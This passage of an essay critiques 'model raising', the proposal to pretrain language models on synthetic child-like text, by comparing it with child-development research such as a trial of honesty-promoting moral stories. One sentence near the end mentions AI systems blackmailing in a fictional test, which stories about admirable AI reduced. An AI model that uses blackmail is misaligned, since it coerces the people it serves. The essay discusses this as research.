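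*Baby Scale* gives some evidence of this. Models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard improved acceptably on grammar with more text. On tests of meaning and world knowledge, they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. A generator with extensive world knowledge can include some of it in even simple dialogues, while parents leave much of it unsaid because the child can see what they mean.

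The student model is trained to match the generator's word choices, and the LlamaTales experiment showed that even a small model can do this well on familiar kinds of story. A toddler's use of language succeeds when it gets them a drink or a toy, and they gain little by using each word as often as their parents do.

In model raising, the student gets its values from a teacher model whose own values Aydin and colleagues consider superficial. They reply that the teacher will behave well as long as nobody tries to manipulate it. That may keep openly harmful text out of the corpus, but it doesn't prevent the errors the teacher makes when it is behaving normally. An experimenter would also have to show that values become harder to remove when they pass to the student.

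### Moral stories and honesty

Children learn norms from people they depend on. They find out what happens when they break a rule, they may feel guilty or proud, and they argue when a rule seems unfair. A model in pretraining learns to predict text in which people express values, which is a much narrower task.

In one of Aydin and colleagues' sample dialogues, a grandfather says, "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you", and the narrator agrees at once. A real child might bring up a classmate who was kind and got hurt. A generator could write that objection into the dialogue, but the model would then learn to predict an objection that someone else had raised and settled. The grandfather's argument is also self-interested, and gives the narrator no reason to be kind to anyone who can't return the favour.

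Stories are the part of moral education that fits most easily into a corpus, so it matters how well they work on children. Children do not become honest simply by growing older. In a common test, the experimenter tells a child not to look at a toy and leaves the room. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which about 35% of three-year-olds lied to hide that they had broken the rule, compared with around 90% of five-year-olds, who are more skilled at lying.

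Sai and colleagues used a version of this test in a randomised trial with five- and six-year-olds. They analysed 108 children, all of whom had peeked. The experimenter came back, told one of three stories, and then asked whether the child had looked. In the positive story, a boy admits to picking his uncle's flowers and the uncle praises his honesty. In the negative story, a father punishes a boy for lying about how he learned to peel walnuts. The control story was about practising swordsmanship.

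| Story | Children who confessed |
|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 36 (8.3%) |
| Lying punished | 5 of 36 (13.9%) |
| Honesty praised | 13 of 36 (36.1%) |

The positive story raised the odds of confessing about sixfold, but so few children confessed that the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 24. The negative story made no significant difference. Nearly two thirds of the children who heard the positive story still lied. In a second experiment, the experimenter told children she would be happy if they told the truth. There, 37.1% confessed with the positive story and 14.3% without it, so adding this appeal to the story had no detectable effect.

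Earlier results were mixed. In Canada, a positive story raised confessions from around 30% to 50%. A study in Romania found no effect, and one in Singapore found an effect at ages three and four but not at five and six. A fourth study found that positive stories worked only when the experimenter encouraged children to be like the hero.

Sai and colleagues see their result as support for the theory that children learn norms by observing others, including characters in stories. But they measured only one answer, a few minutes after the story. The positive story also shows an adult praising a child who confesses, so the children may have learned that confessing was safe. Sai and colleagues suggest that the negative story failed because children were afraid of getting into trouble.

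If so, the story worked partly by changing what the child expected to happen next. A model faces no punishment when it predicts the end of a story, so any effect of the story on its later behaviour needs another explanation, such as the persona account. The trial gives some reason to tell children stories about honest people whom others praise. But it doesn't show that such stories make children deeply honest, so it gives very little reason to think they would do so for a model.

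### What the analogy is still good for

A training method can work without resembling childhood. Drechsler and Plump take from Turing the idea that intelligence can come from a structured process of development, and that an AI system need not imitate children literally. Kutasov and colleagues' stories about admirable AI systems helped reduce blackmail in a fictional test without the parental approval that can motivate a child.

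The ingredients of model raising can be tested one at a time, and the failure of one is little evidence about the others. Synthetic persona pretraining provides some support for an early start, since comments introduced early shifted a model's preferences more than those introduced late. Moving from simple to complex text has the least support, at least for language. Nobody has yet compared training on a corpus in which one narrator reads everything with training on the same corpus in its original form. This controlled-rearing experiment would be fairly simple, apart from the cost of rewriting the corpus.

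The comparison is also useful for studying children, because it shows what a general statistical learner can pick up from similar data. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) defends the comparison for this reason, but says that GPT-2 is not a good model of how children learn.

Differences between children and models can be just as informative as similarities. Frank and colleagues kept the speech the same and replaced the vision network, which nobody could do with a child, and learned how much word learning depends on good vision. Researchers could study replies similarly by training one model in live exchanges with a simulated caregiver and another on transcripts of those exchanges. Both models would train on the same words from the caregiver, but only the first could influence what the caregiver said next.
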